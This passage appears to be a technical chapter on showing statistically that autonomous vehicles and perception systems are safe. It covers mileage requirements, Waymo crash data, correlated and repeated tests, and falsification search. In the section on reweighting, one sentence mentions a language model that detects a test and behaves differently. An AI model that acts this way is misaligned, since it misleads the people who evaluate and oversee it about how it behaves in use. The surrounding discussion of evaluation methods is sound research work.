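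They concede that the bound is "notoriously conservative" and might force developers to abandon systems that are safe enough. At their own limit, though, even a perfect system could not pass. A sharper form of the inequality, also in Hoeffding's article, easily fixes this part of the problem. It covers averages of scores between 0 and 1 and reduces to (1 − p0)^n when every score is zero.

The procedure has two other weaknesses that a sharper bound would not fix. First, it estimates a probability of failure per disturbed image, while the aviation limit is a rate per operating hour. Converting one into the other requires assumptions about how often disturbances occur and how failures on successive images are related. Second, the procedure starts from images that the network recognised correctly, so its estimate excludes cases where the network misses a pedestrian in a clear, undisturbed image.

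### From encounters to miles

Driving does not divide naturally into separate demands, so analysts usually measure the distance driven. If failures occur independently at a constant rate λ per mile, the chance of driving T miles without one is e^(−λT). The rule of three then becomes T ≈ 3/λ0, where λ0 is the highest acceptable rate.

Kalra and Paddock use this approach to calculate how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Their benchmark is the record of American drivers in 2013, when 32,719 people died in crashes, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles. The null hypothesis is that driverless cars are no safer than those drivers. They assume a constant failure rate and treat the human rate as known exactly. To convert miles into years, they imagine a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, which would cover 21.9 million miles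 a year. All the distances in the table are for 95 percent confidence.

| What the test has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20 percent below the human one, with 80 percent power | 11 billion (about 500 years) | 161 million | 65 million |

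The figure of 275 million miles also comes from the rule of three. As with the detector, it is the smallest test that could succeed. A car 20 percent safer than a human driver would have only a 9 percent chance of covering that distance without a death.

The relative uncertainty of a count is inversely proportional to its square root, so estimating the death rate to within 20 percent with 95 percent confidence requires (1.96 / 0.2)², or 96, deaths. The 8.8 billion miles is the distance in which that many deaths would occur at the human rate.

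The fleet would have to drive about 5 billion miles to have an even chance of showing a 20 percent improvement. Kalra and Paddock raise this to 11.3 billion miles for 80 percent power, using a normal approximation. An exact Poisson calculation gives about 12.9 billion miles, and the fleet passes the test if it causes no more than 121 deaths. For a 5 percent improvement at the same power, Kalra and Paddock's formula gives 215 billion miles.

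These distances apply to cars that are only slightly safer than people. A car that prevented four out of five deaths would have an 87 percent chance of passing a 578-million-mile test that allowed up to two deaths. The required distance also depends on the null hypothesis, and Kalra and Paddock mention that a non-inferiority test could need fewer miles. If society accepted cars up to 20 percent worse than people, a car that was 20 percent better would need about 3.6 billion miles for the same 80 percent power.

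They conclude that test driving alone cannot establish safety with respect to deaths and injuries before cars go on sale. They recommend adding simulation, scenario tests and pilot studies, along with regulations designed to change as evidence comes in.

Engineers can sometimes replace miles with encounters. Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, work through a simplified car that must brake for stationary objects on a straight road. The target is fewer than 1 collision in 100,000 kilometres. They split it into two statements that separate studies can support:

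1. The road has fewer than 0.01 objects per kilometre.
2. The perception system fails to trigger braking in time for fewer than 1 object in 1,000.

If both hold, the collision rate is below 0.01 × 0.001, which is the target. The risks of error in the two studies add up, so the tester has to run each at 97.5 percent confidence to reach 95 percent overall. Confirming the second statement then takes 3,688 encounters without a collision, and any ordinary car can collect the data on how often objects appear. Testing the target directly would take about 300,000 kilometres without a collision.

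This bound on the collision rate holds even in the worst case described for the aircraft camera, where failures on successive images coincide. But the breakdown covers only the failures someone has included, so a car that brakes in time for every object but runs a red light would satisfy both statements.

### The dispute over RAND's assumptions

In December 2025, engineers on a system-safety mailing list debated RAND's calculation in a thread titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Derek Jones, a software researcher, called its assumptions simplistic and suspected that RAND had settled on the conclusion before choosing the numbers. He also asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars. He calculated that 100,000 cars, each driving for an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years, and he called RAND's figure of 400 years "just silly".

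His arithmetic is correct, but 100,000 cars in daily use amount to a commercial launch. If they were exactly as safe as human drivers, 96 people would die while the evidence accumulated. In a reply that Les Chambers quotes, Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher at City St George's, University of London, defends the reasoning on these grounds. He distinguishes deciding whether to allow mass use from judging afterwards whether it has been safe enough. He compares this with aviation, where a regulator can see from past accidents that most types of large airliner have been safe. It is harder to predict whether a new type will be one of the rare ones that kill many passengers before anyone fixes the design.

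Jones also objected that most fatal crashes involve two cars, so about half the deaths might not be the driverless car's fault. But counting only deaths for which the car is responsible would make the test harder if the human benchmark followed the same rule. If the benchmark fell by half, the failure-free miles required would double to about 550 million.

Philip Koopman called the study dated and listed reasons why such a calculation might fail to show that a car is acceptably safe. Any software update or change in the surroundings may invalidate earlier experience. The human crash rate varies widely with circumstances, and companies have an incentive to pick a flattering benchmark, such as by comparing easy driving with an average that includes dangerous roads. An acceptable total can also hide negligent behaviour or a transfer of risk from one group to another.

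Peter Ladkin, another safety specialist, thought neither the questions nor the calculations were dated. He and Koopman were partly talking about different things. Most of Koopman's reasons make a favourable mileage record less convincing, so they don't undermine RAND's claim that a short record proves little. Strigini agreed that it is normally wrong to assume the car and the roads never change, but found the calculation useful because it shows how optimistic a claim is even under the best conditions.

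### What the driverless mileage now shows

Since 2016 one company, Waymo, has driven far enough to test RAND's figures. It runs driverless taxis in several American cities and had covered 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). Waymo's own safety page put the total at 271.3 million by the end of June 2026.

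Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the areas where it operates. The approximate crash counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
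| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Chance cannot explain these differences. If Waymo's cars were as dangerous as the benchmark, the probability of three or fewer serious crashes where 58 were expected would be far below one in a billion. The 95 percent upper bound on Waymo's expected number of serious crashes is about 7.8, so the benchmark would have to be more than seven times too high to erase the advantage. Waymo's first reports of this kind used much less data, but the result has held up. The reduction in serious crashes was 85 percent after 56 million miles, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, and 94 percent after 220 million, according to Waymo's June 2026 update.

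Koopman's worry about benchmarks applies here because human crash rates vary by city. By Waymo's figures, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo adjusts its benchmarks for the streets its cars use, and raises the human injury rate because people fail to report about a third of injury crashes. But even if the low Phoenix rates applied everywhere, human drivers would have had about 530 injury crashes, compared with Waymo's 183, and 27 serious crashes, compared with Waymo's 3.

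Results for individual cities are less certain. Waymo reports a 100 percent reduction in serious crashes in both Austin and Atlanta because it had none in either city. Human drivers would be expected to have 3.6 such crashes over the 21.1 million miles Waymo drove in Austin, and 1.9 over the 8.6 million miles it drove in Atlanta. A fleet no better than human drivers would therefore have about a 3 percent chance of having no serious crashes in Austin and a 15 percent chance in Atlanta.

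Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, made their own comparison and found that Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes than human drivers, counting only crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, over roughly 50 million driverless miles, and 4.06 for human drivers.

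This total includes many minor crashes. It also depends on judgement, because companies must report almost any contact and the researchers had to decide which incidents an ordinary driver would have reported. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, they kept only 22 percent of 736 reports on automated vehicles. If they had counted twice as many of Waymo's crashes, the reduction would have been 37 percent. The reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix but 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4 percent higher than the human rate, though the sample was small. For crashes with injuries, the overall reduction was 81 percent, close to Waymo's own figure.

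Waymo's comparison combines deaths with serious injuries, so it does not show how many deaths its cars have prevented. The total of 271.3 million miles is just short of RAND's 275 million, but RAND's figure assumes no deaths. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026), a news report based on federal crash data, describes a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. The motorcyclist appears to have caused the first collision, but RAND's benchmark counts deaths regardless of fault.

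At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused or suffered about 3 deaths over Waymo's distance. At that rate, the probability of seeing at most one death is about 0.21, and of at most two about 0.43. Neither is small enough to reject the null hypothesis that Waymo's cars are as deadly as human drivers. With one death, the company would need 435 million miles to reject it. It has recently been adding about 50 million miles a quarter, so it could reach that distance in less than a year if nobody else died.

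Even this verdict depends on the benchmark. RAND's rate divides deaths by the miles driven by all vehicles, so a two-car collision that kills one person adds one death but both cars' miles. Waymo's comparisons count every crash that involves one of its cars, so the matching human rate would be vehicles involved in fatal crashes per mile, which is higher. If that rate were twice RAND's, one death would give a p-value of 0.02 and two deaths 0.07. On the other hand, RAND's average includes rural roads and motorcycles, and Waymo's benchmarks leave out motorways. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also see the restriction to previously mapped urban roads as a limit of the data.

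The 95 percent reduction in serious crashes is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, because deaths usually come from the same sorts of crash and many people seriously injured in a crash could easily have died. But the inference fails if driverless cars have rare, catastrophic failures of their own, and three serious crashes are too few to rule that out. Waymo collected this evidence by carrying passengers, and RAND was right that nobody could have collected it with a small test fleet before release.

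### One failure in a billion hours

Two papers from 1993 had already applied this reasoning to a much stricter requirement, the civil aviation target of no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Ladkin was disappointed that RAND cited neither, since both had reached the same conclusion almost a quarter of a century earlier.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that nobody can use statistical methods to measure the reliability of life-critical software at failure rates as low as 10^−9 per hour. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate with 95 percent confidence would take 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 342,000 years. A thousand copies running day and night would still take 342 years.

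Butler and Finelli also considered whether redundancy could make the task manageable. Suppose two teams write separate versions of a program, and the system fails only if both fail in the same hour. If each version fails at most once in 100,000 hours and they fail independently, both fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Testing one version would take only 300,000 hours. But the calculation depends on independence, and programmers may make the same mistakes on the same difficult inputs. They concluded that experiments could not justify the assumption at such low failure rates. A joint failure once in 10 million hours would be enough to break the requirement, and 300,000 hours of testing would probably not reveal one.

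Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked instead how much a period of safe operation should change someone's confidence. Strigini wrote in the 2025 thread that the limited running time before certification added almost nothing to whatever an engineer could claim beforehand. If a flight-control system meets the limit of 10^−9, the probability that it runs for 10,000 hours without failing is 0.99999. If it is 100 times worse, the probability is still 0.999. The likelihood ratio in favour of the safer system is therefore only 1.001, so someone who started with even odds would still have practically even odds after a clean run.

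The same 10,000 hours without a failure would be good evidence that a system does not fail as often as once in 1,000 hours, since a system that did would almost certainly have failed by then. Testing for that long can therefore catch gross errors. Confidence in a failure rate near 10^−9 has to come from other evidence, such as the design, the development process or experience with earlier systems. Littlewood and Strigini examined the evidence of this kind that engineers used, and did not find that it made claims of such low failure rates plausible either.

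## Dependent tests, changing systems and repeated testing

The rule of three and its refinements assume that the tester draws independent encounters from real use, that the system doesn't change during testing, that every result is judged correctly, and that the tester looks at the results only once, at the end. Real test campaigns break all of these conditions to some degree, so a run without failures is usually weaker evidence than the formulas suggest. Simple arithmetic can correct only some of the error.

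### Many images from one drive

Suppose a manufacturer has 2,995 camera images of pedestrians from 30 drives, about 100 per drive, and the detector finds the pedestrian in every one. If each image counted as an independent trial, this would be just enough to support a limit of 1 miss in 1,000 images. But images from one drive share the weather, the light, the streets and often the same pedestrian. A detector that finds the pedestrian in the first image will probably do so in the next 99, so those images add little evidence.

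Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which goes back to Leslie Kish:

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of images per drive and ρ is the correlation between the results of two images from the same drive. Dividing the number of images by D gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent images that would be equally informative. With m = 100 and ρ = 0.1, D is 10.9, and the 2,995 images are worth roughly 275.

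| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95 percent upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 1.99 | 1,505 | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 10.9 | 275 | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 59 | 4.9% |
| 1 | 100 | 30 | 9.5% |

Longer drives barely help, because the images from one drive carry no more information than 1/ρ independent images, however many there are. At a correlation ρ of 0.1, that maximum is 10, so the manufacturer would need at least 300 drives to support the limit.

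Correlated tests can provide much less evidence than the same number of independent tests. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention by name, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers were equivalent to only 407 independent answers.

Failures cluster for several reasons. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe how a system's inputs can enter a region where it fails and stay there for a while. A failure can also corrupt the software's internal state and cause the next one. *Towards Causal Physical Error Discovery in Video Analytics Systems* (2024) shows the first mechanism in a surveillance video. When a group of people walks into a dark part of the scene, the software undercounts them in frame after frame.

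A tester cannot estimate ρ from a clean run, because every result is the same. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors for language-model tests whose questions come in groups, but after a clean run this standard error is zero. The tester has to take ρ from earlier campaigns that included failures, or assume a cautious value. In educational research, most such correlations lie between 0 and 0.20, according to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, but there is no reason to expect the same range for camera images.

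Even with some failures, 30 drives fall short of the roughly 50 clusters that *GYROval* (2026) cites as the usual minimum for these standard errors. With 11 to 20 clusters, a test with a nominal error rate of 5 percent has an actual error rate of 8 to 12 percent. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, found in simulations that accurate intervals need two corrections, one to the sample size and one to the degrees of freedom to account for the small number of clusters.

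The figure of 275 is approximate because the design effect describes how much an estimate varies, not how probable a clean run is. Suppose that conditions on 1 drive in 100 make the detector miss a tenth of the images, and that it misses none on the other drives. The miss rate is then 0.001 and ρ is about 0.1, and 30 clean drives provide about as much evidence as 300 independent images. If the miss rate instead follows a beta distribution across drives, a standard model for such variation, with the same average and ρ, the equivalent is about 690 images, still far below 2,995.

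Counting encounters instead of images removes the strongest dependence and better matches how cars use detections. In the system that *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) examines, the tracking software loses an object only after nine consecutive missed detections, so it matters whether misses occur in a row. *How Does Perception Affect Safety* (2023) nevertheless assumes that frames are independent when it calculates how long a detector takes to notice a person. Encounters on the same drive are still correlated because they share the weather and the camera. If that correlation is ρ = 0.1 and each drive has ten encounters, 2,995 encounters provide about as much information as 1,580 independent ones.

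Doubt about whether test results are independent can also limit how much confidence more testing provides. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, calculate the lowest confidence in a system that an assessor's prior beliefs allow after a failure-free run. If the assessor is certain that the results are independent, this confidence keeps rising as the run gets longer. With any doubt, it rises at first, then falls and eventually approaches zero, because a very long failure-free run may mean only that conditions stayed easy. Salako and Zhao find scenarios in which a failure-free record supports less confidence than one with some failures. These are worst cases, and the decline comes later when the doubt is small, but they are a good reason to vary the conditions rather than extend a run on the same roads.

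### Reweighting results to the operational profile

Testers rarely draw their encounters in the proportions of real use. Night-time recordings are often scarce, or a team deliberately collects many of them because they are difficult. If the tester knows which situation each encounter belongs to, reweighting can correct the proportions afterwards:

estimated p = Σ w_k · f_k / n_k, summed over all situations k,

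where w_k is the share of situation k in real use, n_k the number of tests in it and f_k the number of failures. In the earlier example, the detector misses 1 pedestrian in 2,000 by day and 1 in 200 at night. If the tester tries 2,000 encounters of each kind and sees misses at exactly these rates, the raw rate is 2.75 in 1,000. With a tenth of real encounters at night, reweighting brings it down to 0.95 in 1,000.

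The hard part is finding the weights. Wiesbrock proposes what he calls a probabilistically extended ontology, a structured list of everything that can occur in the operational design domain, with frequencies attached. For automatic trains, the modeller does the following:

1. List the objects and conditions that matter, such as track sections, signals, people and weather.
2. Divide each characteristic into classes, such as calm, weak, moderate and strong wind.
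3. State how often each class occurs on its own, and describe the dependencies, for example that there are fewer pedestrians on rainy days.
4. Let an algorithm calculate the probability of every combination.

The tester can then draw new tests from the model or reweight old ones.

Reweighting also changes the strength of the evidence, and Wiesbrock warns that the significance levels need recalibrating. Suppose the detector misses nobody in 2,000 encounters by day and 2,000 at night. A random sample of 4,000 with no misses would comfortably support the limit of 1 in 1,000, but this sample does not. The daytime tests alone are consistent with a daytime miss rate of up to about 0.0015, and since 90 percent of encounters happen by day, p could be as high as 0.00135. The smallest test that could support this limit with no misses splits the encounters in the same proportions as real use, about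 2,700 by day and 300 at night.

Weighting cannot correct for a situation that was never tested. If wheelchair users account for 1 encounter in 2,000 and the test set contains none, the detector might miss all of them, and those misses alone would reach half the limit. If wheelchair users are also missing from the profile, the formula omits them, and the tester knows neither how often they occur nor how the detector responds to them.

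Observing real traffic can at least limit how common such gaps are. If 30,000 randomly chosen encounters all match listed situations, the rule of three puts the combined share of all unlisted situations at no more than 1 in 10,000. This may be fairly cheap because it requires no test of the detector. However, it does not reveal unusual cases within a listed class. A person in a rain cape counts as "pedestrian, night, rain", although the detector may fail far more often on people in capes than on people in coats.

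Wiesbrock proposes dividing the classes further until the failure rate is probably uniform within each one. He concedes that this is hardly possible systematically with realistic resources, but argues that any approximation of the real population is better than none. That is reasonable for an accuracy of 90 percent, but for a failure limit of 1 in 1,000, a rare class that nobody separated can determine whether the system passes. Reweighting cannot correct for a language model that detects a test and behaves differently, since no test prompt shows how it behaves in use.

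### Failures that nobody notices

A test result also depends on somebody noticing the failure. If reviewers notice a share d of the misses, a detector with failure probability p appears to have one of only d · p. The tester must therefore replace p0 with d · p0 in the formula for a clean run:

n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − d · p0) ≈ 3 / (d · p0).

The test needs 2,995 clean encounters if reviewers notice every miss, 3,744 if they notice 80 percent, and 5,990 if they notice half.

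To measure d, the tester can plant known misses among the recordings and count how many the reviewers find. If they find 40 of 50, the estimate is 80 percent, but the true share could be as low as about 68 percent, which would raise the requirement to roughly 4,400 encounters. Planted misses may also be easier to spot than real ones. A person in dark clothing on an unlit road is hard for both the detector and the reviewer to see, so reviewers are likely to overlook the same cases that the detector misses.

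Engineers tend to correct errors that count against the detector, because when a test reports a miss they usually look at the recording and may find that the "pedestrian" was a road sign. Few people check the passes as carefully, so the errors that remain mostly favour the detector.

The correct answer sometimes depends on what would have happened without an intervention. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor that can overrule a car's planned movement. If the monitor lets the car continue, the recording shows whether that was right, but if it makes the car brake and nothing happens, engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise to judge whether braking was necessary. Their statistical model leaves out errors in these judgements. The pedestrian detector raises the same problem when a test driver brakes before the detector has reported anything. Excluding all such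 encounters would remove many of the difficult ones.

The failure probability also depends on the definition of a failure. Kaur points out that a judge who counts borderline answers as harmful measures a higher harm rate for the same language model. Changing the deadline for reporting a pedestrian would change p without changing the detector, so the tester has to set the deadline before the test begins.

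### Does earlier evidence count after an update?

Retraining can change any of a network's responses, so a retrained detector is strictly a new system with an unknown p. Engineers disagree about how much, if at all, the miles driven with the previous version count as evidence about the new one.

Les Chambers, a systems engineer, takes the strictest view. In his reply to Strigini on the system-safety mailing list, he writes that every change to a line of code or a network parameter invalidates a claim based on safe operating hours. He cites the July 2019 outage at the internet company Cloudflare, when one faulty firewall rule took down a large part of the web. Simon Burton of Bosch writes in the University of York's *Are we nearly there yet* (2020) that engineers would have to start over whenever they change the function or its environment, which by his figures could mean 11.6 million kilometres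 without a collision each time. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also requires tests of the same software version. It describes data from earlier versions of a learned component as probably unusable, because nobody can explain what changed between them.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, propose a middle course between reusing all earlier evidence and discarding it. They ask what a car's failure-free winter driving shows about its safety in summer. The assessor is 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous, because difficult scenarios make up 9 percent of driving in summer and 14 percent in winter. In this example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 failure-free summer ones. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the winter record raises the lowest justifiable confidence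 in the car from 84 to 90 percent. The gain levels off as winter driving accumulates, because winter driving alone cannot show whether summer is more dangerous.

This calculation shows that partial credit is possible, but it concerns a change of season with the same software. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software changes to future work. For a retrained network, the assessor would need a reason to be 90 percent confident that the new version is no worse. Chambers and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* doubt that anyone has such a reason. Strigini reports that his group has extended this kind of reasoning to changes in the car, and that strong claims remain hard to prove.

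The dispute is easier to settle for recordings, which stay useful even if the old results are worthless. A detector does not affect the traffic it observes, so engineers can replay the old version's encounters and get results for the new version within hours. Replay works less well for a complete car, because a car that brakes earlier changes what other road users do next. Recordings also stop being a useful test if engineers train on them. If the old version missed six pedestrians and the team retrains it on those six encounters, the new version's success on them proves very little.

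Waymo did not drive its 271 million miles with a single software version, but the record is evidence about how the company develops and checks its software. It supports expecting the next version to be good as long as that process stays the same. Chambers's rule therefore seems too strong if taken literally, since it would also mean that the miles show nothing about Waymo's current cars. The record cannot rule out a bad update, however, so each version still needs its own tests.

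### Repeated attempts and several requirements

A detector exactly at the limit has a 5 percent chance of passing a test with 95 percent confidence. If the manufacturer may try ten times with fresh encounters, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. The same holds for ten slightly retrained versions that are all at the limit. If each redesigned detector is given a fresh start but the changes make no real difference, the manufacturer has about a 40 percent chance of getting a borderline product onto the road, even though each version on its own has only a 5 percent chance of passing.

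The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error among the attempts. With ten attempts, each must meet a 0.5 percent level, which requires 5,296 clean encounters instead of 2,995. If the number of attempts is not known in advance, the tester can start at 2.5 percent and halve the level each time. The first attempt then requires 3,688 clean encounters, and each later attempt requires about 693 more than the one before. The total risk stays below 5 percent however many attempts the manufacturer makes.

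One such scheme, which uses levels of 5 percent, then 5/2 percent, then 5/3 percent and so on, does not guarantee a limit on the overall false-alarm rate, because the sum of the levels grows without limit. *Sequential Structure-Sensitive Residual Diagnostics for PDE Inverse Problems* (2026), which tests methods for detecting errors in physical models, tried this rule on 200 simulated runs with nothing to detect. The rule raised a false alarm in 8.5 percent of them instead of the intended 5 percent.

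Testing several requirements does not always call for a multiple-testing correction. Suppose a regulator sets ten requirements, one for each type of pedestrian, tests each at the 5 percent level, and approves a detector only if it passes all ten tests. A detector that violates one requirement has at most a 5 percent chance of passing that test, and therefore of being approved, so no correction is needed. However, requiring ten passes makes it harder for good detectors to be approved. A detector with an independent 80 percent chance of passing each test passes all ten only 11 percent of the time. Raising its chance of approval to 80 percent requires about a 98 percent chance of passing each test, and therefore larger tests.

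The situation is different when each result stands alone. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi consider testing an AI model for several dangerous capabilities at once. If ten capabilities all sit exactly at their limits, ten independent tests at the 5 percent level, without correction, have a 40 percent chance of wrongly declaring at least one absent. They derive the Bonferroni correction for this case and a less strict one based on the Simes test, which sorts the m p-values and rejects if, for any i, the i-th smallest is at most i · α/m. With p-values of 0.03 and 0.04, Bonferroni requires 0.025 and rejects nothing, while the Simes test rejects because 0.04 is below 0.05. On its own, this rejection shows only that at least one of the two capabilities is below its limit, not which one.

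Testers also need a correction when they claim that several bounds all hold at once. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) applies a Bonferroni correction to two redundant perception systems and gives each its own test data. Together, these steps multiply the number of images by 2.46 at the 5 percent level. The earlier breakdown of a collision rate used 97.5 percent levels for the same reason. A tester who fixed both limits beforehand and wanted only a pass or a fail could have used 95 percent for each.

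### Wald's sequential test

A tester who plans for 4,742 encounters may see two misses in the first 500, or an encouraging run without misses long before the end. Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test during the Second World War. It updates a likelihood ratio after every encounter and lets the tester stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

Take a bad detector with p = 0.001 and a good one with p = 0.0001, a false acceptance risk of 5 percent for the first and a false rejection risk of 20 percent for the second. The procedure is as follows:

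1. Start with a ratio of 1. It measures how much more probable the results are for the good detector.
2. After each encounter without a miss, multiply the ratio by 0.9999/0.999, or about 1.0009.
3. After each miss, multiply it by 0.0001/0.001, or 0.1.
4. Accept the detector once the ratio reaches (1 − 0.20)/0.05, which is 16.
5. Refuse it once the ratio falls to 0.20/(1 − 0.05), which is about 0.21.
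6. Otherwise continue.

If the detector misses nobody, the ratio reaches 16 after about 3,080 encounters. Each miss divides the ratio by ten, which takes about 2,560 more encounters without a miss to offset. If the first miss comes within about the first 830 encounters, the ratio drops below 0.21 and the test ends. If it comes later, the test continues, and a detector with only one miss needs about 5,640 encounters in total to reach 16.

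Wald's limits are approximations, and here a single miss often takes the ratio far below the lower limit. The table compares the actual performance, calculated for this example, with that of the fixed plan that allows one miss in 4,742 encounters.

| True miss rate | Accepted by the sequential test | Average number of encounters | Accepted by the fixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5.6% | 1,420 | 5% |
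| 1 in 2,000 | 31% | 2,680 | 31% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 89% | 3,350 | 92% |

The sequential test makes nearly the same decisions with about 30 percent fewer encounters for the good detector and 70 percent fewer for the bad one. Part of the saving for the bad detector doesn't require a sequential test, because the fixed plan can also stop at its second miss. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report a similar saving in tests for dangerous capabilities, which need up to 40 percent fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. The false acceptance risk of 5.6 percent is slightly too high, and a stricter upper limit corrects it.

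### Tests that stay valid under continuous monitoring

Repeatedly checking an ordinary test as data accumulate is another form of repeated attempt. Suppose the tester checks the p-value after every encounter and accepts the detector as soon as it is below 0.05. A detector at the limit has a 5 percent chance of passing at encounter 2,995, a further chance at 4,742 if it has missed one pedestrian by then, and another at 6,294 if it has missed two. Its total chance of passing by encounter 6,294 is about 9 percent. If the tester never stops, the detector is certain to pass eventually.

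Anytime-valid tests avoid this, and the simplest one needs only a small change to Wald's procedure. The ratio behaves like the money of a gambler who bets that the detector is good. If p is 0.001, the average effect of one encounter is

0.999 × (0.9999/0.999) + 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.9999 + 0.0001 = 1,

so the bet is fair, and if p is higher the gambler loses on average. Someone who starts with 1 unit and makes only fair or losing bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units. The tester therefore accepts the detector when the ratio reaches 1/α, which is 20, and may look at it after every encounter, pause, or extend the campaign without raising the false acceptance risk above 5 percent. A clean run now takes 3,327 encounters instead of 2,995.

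This guarantee is often conservative. In the 200 simulated runs mentioned above, a threshold of this kind raised one false alarm, a rate of 0.5 percent when 5 percent was allowed. If the good detector's miss rate is set at 0.0001, a detector that misses more than about 1 pedestrian in 2,560 tends to lose the bet and may never pass, even if it meets the requirement. The tester can hedge by splitting the initial unit between two bets, one on 0.0001 and one on 0.0005. A detector with no misses then needs about 3,880 encounters to pass, but a detector of middling quality has a better chance of passing.

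Inverting the ratio produces an alarm for systems already in use, including those that a company releases in phases. *Learning to be safe, in finite time* (2020) describes such a test with no time limit. It almost surely detects an unsafe machine and keeps a safe one with probability 1 − α. For the detector, each miss multiplies the ratio by ten and each clean encounter reduces it slightly, so two misses within about the first 1,790 encounters would trigger the alarm. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) calculates how long such a test takes on average. A detector with a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 would run for an average of more than 2,100 encounters before the alarm, and would miss at least two people in that time.

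If a software update makes the detector worse, the old version's good record delays the alarm. After 10,000 clean encounters, the ratio is so low that raising it to 20 takes six misses in quick succession. The operator should therefore reset the ratio to 1 at every update.

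## Searching for failures and estimating how rare they are

Most runs in a random test are encounters that even a poor detector would pass. In a simulator, engineers can use an algorithm to search for encounters in which the car comes closest to hitting somebody. Such a search may need only a few hundred runs to find a failure that thousands of random runs would miss. Other methods use the same simulator to estimate how often such failures occur.

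### From a requirement to a score

An automated search needs a number for how close each run came to failing. Engineers therefore write the requirement in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. Its operators include "always" and "eventually", and each can carry a time limit. A requirement that the car stay at least 1 metre from the pedestrian becomes

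always (distance − 1 metre ≥ 0).

The robustness score is the margin by which a run satisfies the requirement, and a negative score means a violation. The score is the smallest margin at any moment of the run if a condition must always hold, and the largest if it must eventually hold. When a requirement joins two conditions with "and", its score is the lower of their two scores. Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2024), in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, describe the score as how much disturbance a run can withstand before it violates the requirement.

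Suppose the car drives at 12 metres per second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, so it needs 12 metres to stop once the detector reports the pedestrian.

| Conditions | Distance at the report | Gap when the car stops | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight, light coat | 20 m | 8 m | 7 |
| Dusk, light coat | 15 m | 3 m | 2 |
| Dusk, dark coat | 12.5 m | 0.5 m | −0.5 |

The first two runs pass, but the lower score at dusk suggests where to look next. The third violates the requirement, although the car does not touch the pedestrian.

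An optimiser automates this reasoning. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems*, set out a common method, simulated annealing:

1. Pick a random encounter, simulate it and compute its score. Stop if the score is negative.
2. Change the encounter slightly, for instance by darkening the coat, and simulate it again. Stop if the new score is negative.
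3. If the score fell, continue from the new encounter. If it rose by an amount Δ, continue from the new encounter only with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls during the search.
4. After a set number of changes, start again from another random encounter, until the budget runs out.

The search sometimes accepts an encounter with a higher score so that it doesn't get stuck where every small change raises the score. The probability of accepting a rise from 2 to 3 is 37 percent at T = 1 and less than 1 percent at T = 0.2.

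Elimelech and colleagues also describe Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores from earlier tests and uses it to choose the next one. It works less well when a complex requirement makes the score change abruptly. Testing a learned detector is also difficult because its inputs are camera images, which depend on where the car is. Elimelech and colleagues therefore search over descriptions of the surroundings and use the simulator to produce the images.

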